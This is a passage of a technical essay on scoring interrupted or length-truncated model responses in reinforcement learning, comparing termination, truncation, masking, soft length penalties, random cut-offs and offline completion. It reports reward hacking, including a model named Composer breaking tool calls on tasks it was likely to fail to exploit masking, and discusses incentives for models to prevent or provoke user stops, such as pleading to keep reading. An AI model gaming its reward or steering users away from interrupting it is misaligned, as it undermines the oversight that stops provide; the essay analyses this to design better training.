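The fifth row assumes a cautious predictor whose guesses fall too close to zero, and the last row assumes that the ten endings happen to match the true rates.

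Counting every stop as a failure makes the right command less likely by as much as it does the wrong one. It also keeps the incentive to prevent stops, even though completed answers now have to be correct to earn +1.

A value of zero still discourages all three answers if the average score is above zero. But a completed wrong answer now scores −1, so after writing the wrong command, the model does better if the reader stops it. Finishing is then worth −0.8 on average, while being stopped is worth 0.

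Masking teaches nothing from any of the three, so the wrong command goes uncorrected unless other readers let it finish.

Grading the partial text rewards an answer that puts the command first, which helps people who leave early. But it also fails a sound explanation that was cut off before the command, so the model would learn to give commands first even when people need the explanation to choose between them. A more lenient grader that checked only whether the text so far was correct would give that explanation +1, but it would also give +1 to a true and useless opening.

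The last two options rank the three answers correctly. An estimate takes little compute but can be wrong. Generating the endings offline lets us measure the same quantity, but it takes more compute.

### Termination and truncation

Software for reinforcement learning makes a similar choice whenever a run ends early. It can record a termination, a real end with no value after it, or a truncation, a cut in the record with value still to come. Pronovost and colleagues set out the difference through the target towards which training moves the estimated value of the last action:

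$$\text{termination: } -e \qquad\qquad \text{truncation: } -e + \gamma V(s')$$

Here e is 1 if the supervisor intervened and 0 otherwise, s′ is the situation after the action, V(s′) is the estimated reward still to come, and γ is the discount factor. For a stopped response, s′ is the prompt plus the text up to the stop.

With γ at 1 and accurate estimates, a stop after the Git explanation has a target of −1 if it is recorded as a termination and −0.4 if it is recorded as a truncation. After the wrong command, the targets are −1 and −1.8. If the developer removes the penalty e, the targets become 0 and 0.6 after the explanation, and 0 and −0.8 after the wrong command. So even without the penalty, recording the stop as a termination instead of a truncation lowers the target by 0.6 after the explanation and raises it by 0.8 after the wrong command.

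Pronovost and colleagues saw the first of these effects in their simulated lunar lander. They set the reward for interventions to zero throughout and kept the term that holds the policy near its prior, so the lander should have continued to behave like the prior. But they recorded each stop as a termination, and the lander learned to avoid interventions while its success rate collapsed. They explain that an agent can't collect reward after its run ends, and that this loss outweighs everything else in the objective. In their other experiments, they recorded stops as truncations.

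Whether an agent gains or loses by being stopped depends on the rewards it would have received if it had continued. The lander lost by being stopped, but the language models on Çağatan and Zhao's grid gained by ending early because they lost a point at every step.

A developer who scores whole chat responses without a value network gets termination by default, because there is no V(s′) to add. Truncation without a penalty would remove the incentive to influence stops, provided the estimates were accurate. If the reader stops the response at some point with probability q, and the rest is worth V on average, the expected score is

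$$(1-q)\,V + q\,V = V$$

whatever q is. If the estimate is too high by δ for some kind of text, the expected score becomes V + qδ, and the model gains by provoking stops there. If it is too low, the model gains by preventing them. An inaccurate estimate thus brings back a smaller version of the original problem.

### What masking hides

Masking means the developer doesn't have to guess a value for the unwritten text, but it discards the answers on which readers had the clearest opinion. In the earlier four-chunk example, 66% of readers stopped an answer with a visible error in the first chunk, compared with 6% for an answer with no error or with one in the last chunk. Masking would discard two thirds of the answers with an early error and keep almost all of those with a late one, leaving fewer examples for correcting the mistakes readers notice soonest.

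A model can also exploit masking, as Composer did when it broke tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, explain how this happens in PPO, a widely used training method that has a value network, called the critic, alongside the policy. Suppose the developer masks unfinished responses for both networks. The critic then learns the average reward of completed responses, and in the idealized case the policy maximizes

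$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

where R is the reward and C means that the response was completed. Nothing in this objective rewards completion itself. A model that finished one answer in a hundred, always an easy one, could get a perfect score.

They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B with 200 coding problems and a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. When they masked cut-off responses for both the policy and the critic, the reward among completed responses rose, but the share of responses that hit the limit approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Without any masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Masking only for the policy, while the critic still learned from every response, was the most stable and earned the highest overall reward, but two of three runs still collapsed in a later test.

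The policy-only version works better because of an extra term in its update:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + (V_C - V_{\text{all}})\,\nabla \log P(C)$$

V_C is the average reward of completed responses, V_all is the average reward of all responses, and P(C) is the chance of completion. If completed responses score above the overall average, the second term pushes the model towards finishing.

When applied to stopped responses, this repair removes the model's gain from provoking stops but again gives it a mild incentive to prevent them. Suppose completed answers average 0.8 and readers stop 10% of answers, each of which the critic counts as −1. The overall average is then 0.62, so the second term has a weight of 0.18.

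Zhou and colleagues also show that masking can distort the policy's update only in proportion to the share of responses masked. Where stops are rare, as in the Claude Code data, the distortion would start small. It may grow, because training can raise the share of masked responses, as it did in their experiment.

### Answers cut by a length limit

The best evidence on scoring unfinished text comes from reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer. Developers cap the length to save computation, and a response that hits the cap usually has no final answer to check. The default is to count it as wrong. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training techniques, warns that this labels sound reasoning as a failure, particularly early in training. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit the 3,072-token cap at the start, and the paper notes that marking them wrong may make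 the model less likely to write long answers.

*DAPO* (2025) tried two alternatives while training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Masking the cut responses raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. A later version added a soft penalty, which starts before the cap and grows with length. For a response y with a length between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens, it is

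$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \frac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. The team added its techniques one after another, so each gain may depend on the techniques already in place.

Later studies suggest that whether masking or penalizing cut responses works better depends on the cap. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), masking clearly helped under a cap of about 8,000 tokens, but the benefit shrank at 16,000 and had almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, penalizing worked better and also produced more concise answers. The paper's explanation is that a tight cap cuts off so many responses that penalizing them adds a lot of noise, and that this noise decreases as the cap rises.

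Masking also tends to make responses longer. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that the more cut responses the developers of a coding model masked, the faster its outputs grew towards the cap. Masking 30% of them had almost the same effect on growth as masking all. With complete masking, performance rose quickly and then fell. Final results were better when the developers masked only the cut responses that were neither incorrect nor repetitive, so the model still learned from the rest.

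*VL Norm* (2025) compared masking with the soft penalty on a number puzzle. Masking produced the longest responses and the soft penalty the shortest, but neither helped. The paper suggests that the short responses left the model too little room to explore.

Results for harder limits are also mixed. According to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance. But *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that, with a suitable training objective, a reward of 1 for a correct answer under a fixed length and 0 for everything else can match the best available trade-offs between accuracy and length.

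These results come from length limits, which differ from readers in two ways. A limit cuts a response only because of its length, but a reader also reacts to what the text says, so masking stopped responses would lose more information than masking those that hit a limit. Mathematics answers also usually come at the end, so most responses cut by a limit can fairly be described as having no answer yet, whereas a stopped chat response may already contain everything the user wanted. The success of the soft penalty is therefore weak support for a stop penalty. The growth in length under masking is a more relevant warning, because it shows a model drifting towards behavior that the score leaves out.

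### Grading the answer at random cut-offs

A developer can also cut responses on purpose, at points chosen without regard to the text, and grade what is available at each cut. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with a model's reasoning in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*. The word "anytime" in the title comes from anytime algorithms, which can give their best answer so far whenever someone interrupts them.

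The model first reasons for up to 8,000 tokens. The training program then cuts the reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, has the model write a short answer from each partial version, and checks those answers. The objective is the weighted average

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} P_j\, r(x, z_{\le b_j})$$

where x is the question, z≤b_j is the reasoning up to cut-off b_j, r is the grade of the resulting answer, and P_j is the weight of that cut-off.

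With equal weights, reasoning that reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens scores 0.75, because three of the four cuts come later. Reasoning that takes 7,000 tokens scores 0.25. Ordinary training would score both at 1. The method also improves credit assignment, since each stretch of reasoning gets credit only for the grades that come after it.

The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. It was more accurate at every cut-off and at full length than a model trained with GRPO, the standard method of comparing several answers to the same question. The new method also outperformed GRPO when it graded only the full reasoning, so part of the gain came from other changes. But adding the intermediate grades alone improved accuracy and shortened the reasoning. Two ordinary length penalties also shortened the reasoning but reduced accuracy and stability.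 With a 7-billion-parameter model, the new method's advantage across cut-offs reached about five percentage points.

Under random cut-offs, with a grade after each chunk, the four-chunk Git answer would score 1 if the correct command came in the first chunk and 0.25 if it came in the last. The stop penalty ranked these the other way round, at 0.46 and 0.88. Random cut-offs reward useful text that arrives early, and because the developer draws them at random, the model can't delay them by making promises about the ending.

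*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) adds a score for progress between cuts. The score is positive when more reasoning corrects a wrong answer, negative when it introduces an error, and zero when nothing changes. In a chat product, a similar score could discourage a model from adding wrong advice to an already sufficient answer.

Preparing for early cuts can weaken the complete answer, however. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, trained models to give the same answer from a randomly shortened piece of reasoning as a frozen copy gave from the whole. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B:

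| Test | Reasoning allowed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 128 tokens | 26.3% | 63.5% |
| GSM8K | 8,192 tokens | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| Dolci (harder mathematics) | 128 tokens | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| Dolci | 8,192 tokens | 34.2% | 24.2% |

The models also wrote shorter reasoning when nobody cut them off, although the training never rewarded brevity. They lost almost nothing on easy problems, but their full-length score fell by ten points on the harder set, perhaps because those problems need the later steps. Another model gained 13 points at full length on a different test. A developer could reduce the risk of such losses by giving later cuts more weight, as one of Qi and colleagues' versions did.

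These methods also depend on answers that a program can check. For other text, such as an explanation or an apology to a colleague, a developer would need a grader that could judge an unfinished response, and its judgements would be much less reliable.

### What interrupted models write

Partial reasoning often has value, even in models not specially trained to handle interruptions. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) stopped several open models after 10% to 90% of their usual reasoning on mathematics and programming problems and made them answer. Accuracy was generally higher when the interruption came later. A rule that gave every interrupted attempt the same score would not reflect that difference.

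Asking for an answer can overstate the value of a partial text, because a high grade may reflect work that the model did after the cut. Wu and colleagues found that models interrupted early on hard problems sometimes wrote answers up to ten times as long as usual, because they continued reasoning inside the answer. They call this reasoning leakage. When they forced an immediate answer in a fixed format, the mathematics answers became shorter and less accurate, while in programming tasks the models often kept reasoning in code comments. Qi and colleagues limited each answer to 128 tokens, and Silvestri and Cetin allowed 200, which leaves less room for further reasoning.

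Models handled gentler interruptions unevenly. When told to hurry, they sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy on hard problems fell by as much as 30%. New information partway through a problem reduced accuracy by up to 60%, and by the most when it came late. In many of these failures, the model's output questioned the correction and went on solving the original problem. A short note confirming that the correction came from the user fixed this on two easier sets of mathematics problems, but only partly on harder ones.

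This last result is relevant when users stop an answer to correct it. If the model handles the correction badly, a low grade for its next response is weak evidence about the quality of the text the user stopped. However, the researchers mostly inserted corrections into the model's reasoning, whereas chat products usually start a new turn.

### Finishing the answer offline

A developer can also find out how a stopped answer might have ended by restoring the prompt and the partial response, including any hidden reasoning, and letting the model continue from there as many times as needed. A car trip that a passenger ended early can't be replayed this way. For a coding agent, the developer also has to restore its files and running programs, which is harder.

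*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) uses this idea to decide when one language model should interrupt another. It splits a message into chunks and treats the end of each chunk as a possible interruption point. From each point, it simulates the rest of the conversation several times and averages the success rate and the number of tokens. Training a listener on the interruptions that saved tokens without hurting the result reduced communication by 32.2%.

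The same study shows why a stop can be a poor measure of the text's quality. When the researchers simply told a small model to interrupt once it had heard enough, it interrupted too soon, even though nothing was wrong with the messages it cut off. In a guessing game, its success rate fell from 74% to 50%, and conversations grew from 346 to 461 tokens because the players needed more rounds. Human readers may be better judges of when to stop, but simulated endings could help identify good answers that an impatient reader stopped just before the useful part.

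The estimates are noisy. If 80% of endings are correct, the average of ten grades has a standard error of about 0.25 on the scale from −1 to +1, and halving that error takes forty endings. If 100 responses in a batch of 1,000 are stopped, drawing ten endings for each would mean generating another 1,000 endings. The developer could generate fewer by starting with a few for each response and drawing more only where those disagree.

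Offline endings remove the incentive to prevent stops only if the same grader also scores completed responses. If completed responses still earned an automatic +1, the Git explanation would score +1 if the reader stayed and 0.6 if the reader left, so a plea to keep reading would still raise its expected score. With one grader for both, the explanation averages 0.6 whether the reader stays or leaves. The grader would also read the last chunk of every answer, where the stop penalty does not correct mistakes.

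The grader may still lack information the reader had. A user may know that colleagues already have the commit, or that the suggested command doesn't exist on their system, while the answer looks sensible to the grader. The grader may also overlook the order of events. In one Git answer in ten, the model would have corrected `--hard` later on, and a grader that read the whole text might give it +1, even though someone who ran the command as soon as it appeared would already have lost their work. An automated grader can also accept a persuasive wrong ending as correct, as many of the reviewers did in Wen and colleagues' study.

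Showing the grader the user's next message would recover some of this knowledge. For example, a user who writes "That would delete my work" is pointing out a fault the grader might have missed. The developer would need to include the next message for completed responses too. Otherwise, stopped responses would be graded more strictly, and the model would again gain by preventing stops.

Stops could still help the developer decide which responses to review. If readers often stop answers that the grader rates highly, people can examine a sample to find out whether the readers already had what they needed or the grader missed a fault. They can then correct the grader for all responses without making stops part of any response's score.
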